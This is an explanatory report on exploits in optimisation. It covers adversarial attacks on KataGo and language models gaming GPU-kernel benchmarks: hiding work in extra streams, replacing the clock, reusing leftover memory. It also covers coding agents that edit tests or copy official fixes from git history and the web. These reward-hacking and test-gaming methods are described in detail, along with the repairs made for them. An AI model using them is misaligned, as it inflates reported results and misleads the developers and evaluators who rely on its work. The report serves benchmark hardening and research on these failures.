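The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo used no search. The adversary took one corner of the board and left stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo then passed too early, and the adversary also passed, which ended the game. Under the computer rules used, KataGo earned nothing for territory that still contained enemy stones, so it lost.

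Wang and colleagues patched this with a hard-coded rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay in permanently safe territory. The first adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched version still won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search.

The researchers trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found a completely different exploit. The adversary let KataGo build a ring around a small group of adversary stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the small group first, which is easy even for an amateur. But its estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

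This *cyclic* attack won 95.7 percent of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. It also won 72 percent of 50 games against the original at 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. But the adversary loses to human amateurs, because it plays badly against anyone who isn't vulnerable to the attack.

People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90 percent of games. The expert also won after giving the bot nine stones at the start, which is normally an enormous advantage.

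### Training on examples of the attack

Wu responded in December 2022 by adding examples of the cyclic attack to KataGo's training. About 0.08 percent of its self-play games started from positions with the attack already under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

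Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found two exploits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had trained on cyclic positions for a year. One was another cyclic attack. The other, the "gift" attack, got KataGo to give up two stones needlessly. KataGo then needed to take one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade it, and a group that had seemed dead survived.

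Wu added positions from both attacks in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 percent, and the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91 percent to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which used a larger, longer ring.

The table shows the cyclic attack against KataGo's official networks. A GPU-day is one day of computing on a V100 graphics processor. The first adversary started training from scratch, the second started from the first, and the last two started from the second.

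| Network attacked | Added training for the attack (GPU-days) | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the examples | 2,223 | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The examples gave KataGo some protection, since none of the later attacks was as successful as the first. But the protection didn't grow steadily. The attack on the May 2024 network took the least compute of the four and did better than the two before it, even though that network had trained on the most examples.

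The researchers also had to patch the scorer used to train the gift adversary. Training games stopped after 900 moves, and the program scored the board as it stood. The adversary learned to drag out 59 percent of its games to the limit with fights in which the players repeatedly recaptured single stones. They worried that it was stopping in positions that counted as wins but would have become losses with further play.

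The researchers first scored every stalled game as a loss, worth −1, which reduced the share of such games to 22 percent. But the training score also depended on the margin, and a total defeat could score about −1.35, so an adversary that was losing badly could still gain by stalling. When the researchers lowered the score for stalled games to −1.6, the stalling stopped. Like the flowerpot penalty in the vacuum robot example, the penalty worked once it was worse than any normal result.

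### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence Tseng and colleagues tested repeated the process systematically. They started with the original KataGo network of June 2022 and the first cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. About 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, a far larger share than in the official training, and the rest were self-play.

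KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100 percent. It also continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, probably in part because its training data still included all the earlier games.

The defence worked much less well against new attacks. The ninth adversary won 59 percent of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. The researchers did not produce a tenth defence because they had used up their computing budget.

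They also trained two outside adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions of KataGo. Extra search was a good defence against both. When KataGo's search increased from 512 visits, already a superhuman setting, to 4,096, one adversary's win rate fell from 81 percent to 4 percent and the other's from 91 percent to 5 percent.

The repeated training also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the original network won 66 percent of its games against the final defended one. Wu was less willing to give up playing strength for safety, which is one reason the official training used so few examples.

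### A different kind of network

The weakness might also have come from the design of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group was safe, and that this rule failed on large rings. A *vision transformer* can combine information from distant parts of the board more directly, so it might avoid the mistake.

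Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch for 563 GPU-days. They estimated that with 32,768 visits it played at roughly the level of the best humans, and at that setting it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against it, won only 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. But after the adversary trained for about 400 more GPU-days, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits.

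The new design therefore did not remove the weakness, although a much deeper transformer might do better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Tseng and colleagues report that a 2024 network combining both designs is more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable to cyclic positions.

They suspect self-play is the common cause. An agent that only plays copies of itself may never meet an opponent that builds such rings, and so may never learn to judge them. Idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently had not reached one.

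### One attack or several

Whether these attacks count as new exploits depends on how broadly we define an exploit. The later cyclic attacks differ mainly in the size, shape and position of the ring and of the group inside it. In the nine-round experiment, for example, the inner group was very large in the second round, small in the fourth to sixth, and a small diamond in the ninth. A person can defend against the usual versions the same way, by capturing the inner group in time, but KataGo had to learn the variations separately.

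This makes the cyclic attacks a good example of the nearest unblocked strategy. Each patch blocked the attack that KataGo had trained on, and the next adversary found a similar one. The patch for early passing, by contrast, was a rule that covered every position in which passing could still lose KataGo the game, so a small change to the trick could not get around it.

The gift attack was a new kind of attack, but it probably wasn't a side effect of the patches. When Wu examined older KataGo networks, he found that they also misjudged the positions the attack produced. The weakness had been there before anyone exploited it, unlike the loopholes that Lenat said the 1982 rule changes had introduced into the fleet game.

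One of the outside adversaries, known for its "atari" attack, is harder to classify. It leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture and builds a ring from pairs of stones that are normally well connected. It then threatens to split one pair, and when KataGo tries to save the connection, the adversary captures the whole ring. The paper treats this as a complicated cyclic attack, while the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, calls it qualitatively new.

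The choice of starting point also made cyclic attacks more likely, because most of the later adversaries began as copies of one that already used a cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues started two from an earlier version that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. One found the gift attack and the other found the atari attack. More starts like these might have found more kinds of exploit.

### The cost of an attack

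Even if no patch stops every attack, a patch can still be useful by making attacks require more computing power. Tseng and colleagues define one kind of robustness as the least computing power needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Nobody can measure this minimum directly, because an untried training method may always need less. Each successful attack shows only that the minimum is no higher than the computing power that attack used.

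The patch for early passing seems to have considerably increased the compute needed to find an exploit. The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train and the cyclic one took 2,223, about 110 times as much. But the cyclic adversary had also trained against KataGo with deep search, which the passing trick could not beat. A fairer comparison is with the earliest version of the cyclic adversary that could beat KataGo at a single visit. That version took 164 GPU-days, about eight times as much as the passing adversary.

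The nine-round experiment shows how much computation a longer series required. The last column shows the deepest search that KataGo used while the adversary trained against it.

| Round | Training KataGo (GPU-days) | Training the adversary (GPU-days) | KataGo's deepest search in attack training (visits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
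| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The adversary's compute alone doesn't show a clear trend because the researchers stopped some runs early, but the last column helps to interpret it. The adversary reached 1,024 visits with 238 GPU-days in the first round, but needed 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512 visits in the ninth. Attacks in the ninth round therefore seem to have needed at least four times as much compute as in the first.

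Some of the increase came from changes in the experiment. From the fourth round, KataGo used a stronger method to choose its moves in training. The researchers also used about 420 GPU-days of that round on a training schedule that they later thought they could have skipped.

The ninth adversary beat the fifth, sixth and eighth versions of KataGo, even at 4,096 visits. Those versions had looked unusually robust because their own adversaries did poorly against them. Tseng and colleagues think these earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining mediocre attacks. If one training run uses a lot of compute, that can reflect bad luck in the search as well as a good defence.

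The same may be true of the official network of December 2023. The adversary trained against it needed 1,098 GPU-days. A later adversary, trained against the May 2024 network, needed only 293, yet it won 35 percent of its games against the December network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27 percent for the first adversary. Wang and colleagues had thought it plausible that much more training on examples would eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much compute. This result gives little support to that idea, at least for the small number of examples in KataGo's official training.

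A defender also has to block every exploit, because an attacker needs only one that works. Defending against a known attack took less compute than the attack in every round. Over nine rounds, the researchers spent 5,114 GPU-days on attacks and 282 on defences, a factor of 18. But the entire series of attacks that led to the ninth adversary used about a quarter as much compute as the network it beat, including that network's original training.

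Tseng and colleagues propose two complementary ways to make a Go program robust. One is to develop cheaper methods of finding varied attacks, so that KataGo could train on far more of them for the same money. The other is to try methods besides training on known attacks. Other forms of multi-agent learning might discover strategies like the cyclic attack on their own and remove the weakness through training. The defender could also keep learning while an attacker searches for an exploit, whereas all the adversaries in these experiments trained against fixed opponents.

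These results are more than two years old. The last network attacked dates from May 2024, and the attacks did not cover the larger type of network that KataGo began to release that month. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still gives KataGo as an example of a program with exploitable weaknesses, but it refers to the earlier attacks. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.5 list experimental support for training transformers but no defence against cyclic attacks. None of this shows how easily a new adversary could beat the current program.

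Ordinary playing strength was also a poor guide to robustness in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents for the game, and agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. But the experiment used only one attack run per defence, so some of the gap may come from luck in training the attackers.

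## Code written for speed: language models and repaired benchmarks for graphics chips

Several research groups use language models to write fast programs for graphics chips. A test harness scores each program by running it, checking its output and measuring how long it takes. Unlike the hiders in hide-and-seek, the harness doesn't learn to block exploits, so someone has to notice each one and repair the code. In 2025, two groups announced speed-ups that came partly from flaws in the harness. By 2026, others were counting such exploits and testing the repairs.

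### What the harness checks

A *kernel* is a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Programmers usually write kernels for Nvidia's chips in CUDA, an extension of C++. Faster kernels make neural networks cheaper to run, but few people can write them.

Most of the work uses *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks. Each task is written in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. A hundred tasks consist of a single operation, another hundred combine a few operations, and fifty are whole networks. The model receives the PyTorch program, called the reference, and has to write a faster replacement.

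The harness runs both programs on the same random inputs and compares their outputs number by number, allowing small differences for rounding errors. If the outputs match, it times both programs and divides the reference's time by the candidate's to get the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 means the candidate is twice as fast.

The comparison fails when the right answer is too easy to produce. One type of task applied softmax, which turns *n* numbers into fractions that add up to 1, then averaged them. The result is always 1/*n*, so a kernel can return it without reading the input. In other tasks, the correct outputs were within the permitted error of 0.01 from zero, so a kernel that returned only zeros could pass. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's developers, reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, removed 43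 tasks for such flaws.

KernelBench's timing method has a different weakness. A program hands work to the graphics chip and carries on without waiting for it to finish. The work queues up in a *stream*, and KernelBench placed one time marker before the candidate's work and another after it, both in the main stream. If the candidate sends its work to a second stream, the closing marker can be recorded before that work finishes. If an operation takes 4 milliseconds but the markers are only 0.05 milliseconds apart, the harness records an 80-fold speed-up, although the chip still needs 4 milliseconds. The second stream has usually finished by the time the harness compares the outputs, so the answer is correct.

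A candidate can also replace the clock. The candidate normally runs in the same process as the harness, where Python lets it overwrite almost any function. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clock that always returns zero, which makes the measured speed-up infinite.

A third way to cheat uses leftover memory. A chip doesn't normally wipe memory when a program releases it, so if the reference runs first, its correct output may still be there when the candidate kernel requests space for its own result. If the kernel receives the same space and does nothing, it will appear to have computed the correct answer in almost no time.

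### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. The system prompted several language models for new versions of a kernel, tested them, and gave the models up to five correct ones when prompting for the next batch. This is an evolutionary algorithm in which language models write the mutations. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system's kernels matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those tasks. For a few operations, the speed-up was 50 times or more.

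Sakana also published the kernels, and outsiders examined them. Four days later, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some were bogus. In a statement quoted in the article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in some cases. Sakana didn't explain the exploit in the statement, but the leftover-memory trick fits the description. It added that the system could exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, said it had made the harness more robust, and promised revised results.

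In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer version of the system on the 200 simpler tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some of the false speed-ups were between 50 and 120 times. If about 40 of the 200 tasks were flawed, the average speed-up on those tasks must have been almost 10 times.

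The new numbers are not a direct correction of February's median of 1.52, because the system, the set of tasks and the type of average had all changed. A median also hides exploits, because it hardly changes if a tenth of the kernels have a measured speed-up of 100 instead of 1.5, while the mean rises by about 10. The February median may therefore have been nearly right even though some of the most impressive kernels were worthless.

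The record shows a memory exploit and an exploit in the tasks within one project, but it does not show that the second followed a patch for the first. Sakana already knew about both kinds in February, and the September kernels passed KernelBench's checks, not necessarily Sakana's repaired ones.

The September paper also introduced robust-kbench, a harness that tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting conditions. On its tasks, the system reached speed-ups of up to 2.5 times for forward computations. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) still used Sakana's original archive, but screened its kernels. For each of 59 tasks, it took the fastest correct kernel that neither gamed the benchmark nor merely called PyTorch.

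### Kevin-32B

Kevin-32B is a language model that Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) describe in *Kevin*. The team, from Stanford and the company Cognition AI, used reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench tasks and let the model revise each kernel after seeing its test results. An incorrect kernel scored zero. A correct one scored

0.3 + (time of the reference) / (time of the kernel)

One exploit was to copy the reference instead of writing a kernel. A copy is correct and runs at the same speed, so it scores 1.3. A new kernel that is correct but takes twice as long scores 0.8. Copying is therefore the best option for a model that can't yet beat PyTorch, just as emptying its bag on the carpet was the best option for the vacuum robot.

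The team tried a smaller model, but it exploited the reward and failed to learn. They switched to a stronger one, QwQ-32B, which wrote enough correct kernels at the start to earn reward for them. This made honest solutions easier to find, but copying would still have earned reward. The team therefore added strict checks, including a requirement that the answer consist only of CUDA code. This requirement works as a whitelist because it permits only one way of writing the answer.

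When the team tried giving extra credit for code that compiled or ran, the model exploited this too, producing kernels that compiled but didn't compute the right result. The team removed the exploit by leaving that credit out of the final score.

On 100 test tasks, the average speed-up over PyTorch rose from 0.53 for QwQ-32B to 1.10 for Kevin, taking the best of 16 attempts at each task and counting failures as zero. Kevin's code was thus only 10 percent faster than PyTorch on average, which gives a sense of the gains made without exploits in 2025. These numbers compare a model before and after training, so they don't measure how much the exploits had added to reported speed-ups.

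### CUDA-L1

The same month, a team called DeepReinforce announced a far larger gain. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) described a model trained on all 250 tasks and at first claimed an average speed-up of 17.7 times, with a maximum of 449 times.

The team had measured carefully. Each test had a chip to itself and ran for up to half an hour, with the reference and the candidate taking turns in random order. If a kernel was more than three times as fast as the reference, the team measured it again on another chip of the same type. These precautions deal with random errors, but an exploit gives the same false result on the second chip. The team also reported similar speed-ups on other types of chip, such as 17.8 on one and 19.0 on another, as evidence that the kernels were portable, but an exploit that distorts the timing also works on different types of chip.

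Of the 250 kernels, 82 hid work from the timer by running it in extra streams. If the other 168 had an average speed-up of about 3, these 82 must have averaged nearly 50 to produce the overall average. Li and colleagues changed the harness so that the timer stopped only after the extra streams had finished. Their main results, evidently measured with the repaired timer, show an average speed-up of 3.12, a median of 1.42 and a maximum of 120.

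Even these numbers may be too high. The average is almost the same as the 3.13 that Sakana's team measured before excluding flawed tasks, and the maximum matches the top of their range of false speed-ups. The two systems are different, so these matches could be a coincidence. But the CUDA-L1 results also cover all 250 tasks, including those METR had removed.

The model found two other exploits. It reduced the size of the problem, for example by processing fewer inputs at once. It also stored results and returned them when a new input occupied the same place in memory as an earlier one. These stored results should have failed the comparison, but some were close enough to pass.

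The order in which the three exploits appeared is not recorded. The instructions to the model forbid stored results and changed problem sizes but don't mention streams, so the team had probably seen the first two exploits when it wrote the instructions and discovered the third later. If so, the third was a new exploit after a patch within one project, though the patch was weak because breaking an instruction didn't change a kernel's score. Li and colleagues concluded that instructions alone could not solve the timing problem.

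They also added a second language model to inspect any kernel whose reward suddenly jumped, using the three most similar cases from a database of earlier exploits. This check was a blacklist that could also recognise some similar exploits, and it caught a little over 60 percent of the exploits. Another measure limited the reward for a single kernel, so a false 100-fold speed-up received no more reward in training than a much smaller one, but it could still receive more than a genuine result.

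| Project | Main exploits | Repairs | Average speed-up before | Average speed-up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI CUDA Engineer | Skipping the correctness check, flawed tasks | New harness, flawed tasks excluded | 3.13 | 1.49 |
| Kevin-32B | Copying the reference | Only CUDA code allowed, stronger model | No comparable figure | 1.10 |
| CUDA-L1 | Extra streams, smaller problems, stored results | Clock waits for all streams, instructions, inspection | 17.7 | 3.12 |

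Each team in this table trained its own system and made its own repairs, so the three rows aren't one sequence. For example, the extra streams in CUDA-L1 were not a response to Sakana's patch. The similarities show that different optimisers find the same weak points in the same benchmark. However, the Stanford lab writes that new exploits emerge after it patches known ones, and that they are often harder to detect. Its claim carries some weight because it sees far more submissions than any one team, but it gives no dated examples.

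### Counts from 2026

Later benchmarks include defences from the start, and some report the exploits they catch. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of the total, though its checks may have missed other exploits. In 259 of the rejected submissions, the agent calculated at lower precision than the task required and converted the result back at the end. Another 134 replaced timing functions, 100 hid work in extra streams, and 67 stored the answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed run.

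Extra streams appeared in 2.5 percent of these submissions, compared with 33 percent of CUDA-L1's kernels. The tasks and models differ, but training probably explains part of the gap, because CUDA-L1 had been rewarded for the trick many times before anyone fixed the timing.

Exploits remain attractive because real speedups are hard to achieve. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found that on tasks that consist mostly of arithmetic, current models rarely beat PyTorch's own compiler, which speeds up programs automatically. As with Krčah's jumping creatures, an exploit can score far higher than a small legitimate improvement.

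*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) found six types of exploit in one training project. Several of them use PyTorch's own routine while appearing to have written a kernel. The simplest just calls the routine. If a designer requires the answer to contain a kernel, another exploit defines one and never runs it. If the kernel has to run, another runs it and ignores the result. If the result has to be used, another passes the PyTorch routine's output through a kernel that copies it unchanged. The paper doesn't say that the exploits appeared in this order, so this isn't a history of patches, but it does show that the nearest unblocked strategy was available at each step.

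### A loop of attacks and patches

Zhong and colleagues ran an experiment that the earlier cases lack, alternating attacks and patches on KernelBench within one project. One language model, the *hacker*, looked for a way to get a high score without solving the task. Another, the *fixer*, changed the harness to block that exploit. The researchers kept a patch only if a known correct solution still passed. They ran this process on 100 tasks in parallel for about a day, and the fixers shared their patches.

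The hacker could read the harness's code, and it kept finding new exploits through all 14 iterations. One exploit relied on the speed-up being a ratio, which rises when the reference slows down as well as when the candidate speeds up. The hacker searched the computer's memory for the reference program and made it do useless multiplications before each timed run. The harness reported a speed-up of 93,862. Hackers that couldn't read the code never found this exploit in 49 attempts at the same task.

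To measure progress, Zhong and colleagues collected 15 exploits from published reports and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turn them into 133 attacks on a matrix multiplication task. It also wrote 49 attacks without hints and 49 honest solutions.

| Version of the harness | Attacks with hints that succeeded | Attacks without hints that succeeded | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
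| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Iteration 5, as the fixers left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 5, with over-strict patches relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Final, as the fixers left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Final, with over-strict patches relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The original harness let through most of the published attacks, more than a year after the first reports of such exploits. The fixers' final version stopped them all but also rejected every honest solution. One of its patches disabled a Python feature that some attacks used, but PyTorch's standard tool for loading custom kernels also needed it. Nobody noticed because the known correct solution didn't use that tool and kept passing. At iteration 5, the harness seemed secure mainly because it rejected almost everything, and most of the attacks worked again once honest solutions could pass. By the end, it could block the attacks and accept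 the honest solutions.

The zeros in the last row have two limitations. Zhong and colleagues generated the attacks once and ran the same ones against every version, without letting the attackers adapt. KataGo's old adversary also won no games after a patch, until the researchers trained it further. The second limitation is that an attack counted as successful only if it produced a reported speed-up of at least 12. A trick that turned a real speed-up of 1.1 into a false 3 would have counted as a failure, though it would be enough to mislead a benchmark where real gains are that small.

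The loop can also stop too early. In a version where the hacker couldn't read the code and the fixers didn't share patches, the search ended at iteration 2 because the hacker found no more exploits. More than half of the attacks with hints still worked afterward, and another model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded as often as it had against the original harness.

### Repairs that close a class of exploits

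If a kernel runs in the same process as the harness, it can change the clock, the comparison or the reference. A ban on overwriting the clock function covers only one of these. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs the clock and the accuracy check in separate processes, which the kernel can't modify. Like Eurisko's protected code, this also blocks methods that nobody has thought of. The fixers in Zhong's experiment similarly put the reference and the candidate kernel in separate processes, which kept the candidate from slowing down the reference.

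Even a separate clock has to stop at the right time. Li and colleagues' repair waits for each extra stream that the harness has identified, so it works only if the harness finds them all. A harness that waits for the whole chip to finish doesn't need to identify each stream. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a different family of chips, checks its timing functions and rejects any run in which they no longer appear trustworthy, though this works only for changes it can detect.

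Fresh random inputs stop a kernel from using answers prepared in advance, provided that the harness also checks the output of the timed run. Otherwise the kernel can calculate the answer once for the check and return the stored copy during the timed run. Random inputs can't help with the softmax task, which has the same answer for every input, so the task itself has to be changed. The Stanford lab repaired or replaced many such tasks, but it left its more varied random inputs off by default.

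Reducing the permitted error helps less. *The FM Agent* (2025) reduced it from 0.01 to 0.0001. A kernel that returns zeros then fails if the correct outputs are around 0.005, but still passes if they are smaller than 0.0001.

The Stanford lab's most general check compares a kernel's reported time with the shortest time the chip could take. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 990 trillion per second at the relevant precision. Any time below 0.138 milliseconds must therefore be false, whichever exploit produced it. But a kernel that needs 1 millisecond and has a reported time of 0.2 would pass, so the lab still recommends that people read the code of any kernel with a very high score.

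## Programs scored by tests: from GenProg to today's coding agents

A kernel has to be fast as well as correct, but most software only has to work. Programmers check this with tests, short pieces of code that run a program and compare the result with the expected one. Researchers who want a computer to write or repair software often use these tests to score the programs it produces. The optimiser then searches for a program that passes the tests, but that program may still not work.

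### GenProg

GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty programs. It scores each altered version by how many tests it passes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes three of its exploits.

MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg passed them by making the program return an empty list every time. In other experiments, the scorer compared each program's output with correct answers in text files. One program deleted the files, and the scorer then gave perfect marks to it and every other program. In another project, researchers limited the processor time a program could use, so that none would run endlessly. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes no processor time but would have exceeded a limit on elapsed time.

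These were separate projects, so none of the exploits followed a patch for another. According to the collection, researchers eventually got properly repaired programs in all three cases by updating the scorer or forbidding certain behaviour. "Eventually" suggests that this took more than one attempt, but the anecdotes don't describe the changes.

The sorting program shows why one attempt may not be enough. For the input 3, 1, 2, the table shows which outputs would pass four possible tests.

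| What the test requires | Empty list | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in order | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| In order, at least one number | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| In order, as many numbers as the input | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| In order, the same numbers as the input | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The second and third tests each block the exploit above them but allow another. The last test defines sorting exactly, so no wrong output can pass. A program could still memorise the answers to the test inputs, but fresh random inputs would prevent that. Few programming tasks have such a short and complete definition.

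### Tests that contradict the task

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a program over many steps. It often has access to the tests, so it can write code to pass them instead of doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents do this by using tests that no honest solution can pass. For example, if the task description says that a function should return 4, the test may require 5. The instructions were to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed must have cheated.

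"ImpossibleBench" altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles. In one version of each task, a single test expected a wrong answer, and in the other, two tests contradicted each other. On the first version, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9 percent of the LiveCodeBench ones.

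The table shows how the rate changed with the conditions on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

| Condition | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Looser instructions | 66% | not given | 55% |
| Strict instructions and a way to stop | 9% | 12% | fell much less |

In the last condition, which added no prohibitions, an agent that noticed an error in the task could end the run by asking for a person to step in. Without this option, an agent whose solution failed received the test results and had to continue until its turns ran out, even if it had already recognised that the task was impossible.

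Hiding the tests from the agents cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary SWE-bench tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of this loss and stopped agents from editing them. Agents could still write code that recognised a particular test, or create an object that counted as equal to anything. Claude models did more than 79 percent of their cheating by editing tests, so read-only access worked especially well on Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods, more of which still worked when the tests were read-only.

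None of these models had trained under the new conditions. If Claude models trained with read-only tests, they might learn to use the remaining methods more often, much as further training let KataGo's adversary win again.

### Telling the model not to cheat

An instruction is the easiest patch to apply. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, the strictest instruction in *ImpossibleBench* reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent and o3's from over 85 percent to 33 percent.

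Both the loosest and the strictest wording banned changes to the tests. The loosest also told the model to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that cheated was still obeying part of its instructions. The strictest told it to stop and explain the error if a test was wrong, rather than shape the code to pass. Some of the improvement may therefore come from removing a contradiction in the instructions.

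In June 2025, METR added different sentences to a task for o3 and got a much weaker effect. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
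| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5 percent, which would fit 20 runs for each prompt. If so, the difference between 80 and 70 percent is only two runs and could easily be chance. The rise to 95 percent is three runs, so it is also weak evidence that the request increased cheating. But the table shows that o3 still cheated in most runs after a direct request not to.

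The two studies used different tasks, so we can't compare the wordings directly. One possible reason for the gap is that "do not cheat" leaves the model to decide what counts as cheating, while the strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* described the forbidden behaviour and gave the model something else to do.

### Answers left in the repository

SWE-bench uses bugs that programmers have already fixed. It gives the agent a project as it was just before the fix, then runs tests that the official fix passes. The agent isn't supposed to see the fix.

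The weak point was Git, the software most projects use to record their history as a series of snapshots of the whole project, called commits. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that returning a project to an old commit does not delete the later ones. The official fix could therefore still be on the agent's disk. In 2025, researchers discovered that agents could find and copy it.

Unlike GenProg's exploits, copying the correct answer produces a program that works, so a better test can't detect the copying. To stop it, the designers have to remove the answer or examine how the agent got it.

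SWE-bench's agents work in ready-made copies of each project, called task images. The benchmark's developers removed the later commits from these images and did more cleaning in early 2026. But in June 2026, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reported that Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, had been using images from before the fix. Other benchmarks built in the same way had similar leaks.

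### New routes to the same answer

The fullest account of what happened after such a patch comes from Poolside, a company that trains coding models. One of its models gained 20 percent over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a related benchmark, and reached about 64 percent, enough for first place. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe three exploits and what the company did about each:

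| Where the agent looked for the fix | Response |
|---|---|
| Later commits in the local history | Remove them |
| The project's page on GitHub, a site that hosts code | Block GitHub |
| Web archives, other code hosts and package registries | Tell the agent not to copy solutions |

A package registry distributes software releases, and a release made after the fix contains it. Some of these attempts failed. Blocking GitHub also caused trouble for parts of the benchmark that needed the site to install software. The instruction measurably reduced cheating but did not end it, and the team concluded that benchmark design alone can't solve the problem while agents have network access.

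Adams and colleagues describe a sequence of exploits and the patches they wrote in response, but they give no counts for each stage, and their examples come from more than one benchmark. Some agents may have been searching the web from the start, and the team may have noticed only after closing the easier route.

Alibaba's Qwen Team saw a similar change during training, according to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The team first removed the links and labels in each repository that led to future commits. Later in training, agents learned to reconnect the repository to GitHub or download the project again. The team kept the network on because agents also need it to install packages and read documentation. It blocked any command that contained both a repository link and the name of a download tool, and told the agent why.

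After this patch, the team inspected the agents' work by hand and reported that the patch had effectively eliminated reward hacking. This is one of the few sequences here that end with a patch that reportedly held. The rule is still a blacklist, though, and as the team describes it, it wouldn't match a request to a package registry for a later release, which Poolside's agents tried. Either Qwen's agents never found that route or the inspection missed it.

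*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that its agents also found answers outside the commit history, copying code from a folder of build files and from a second copy of the source. The team removed both, along with the commits that revealed answers, and protected the test files from changes.

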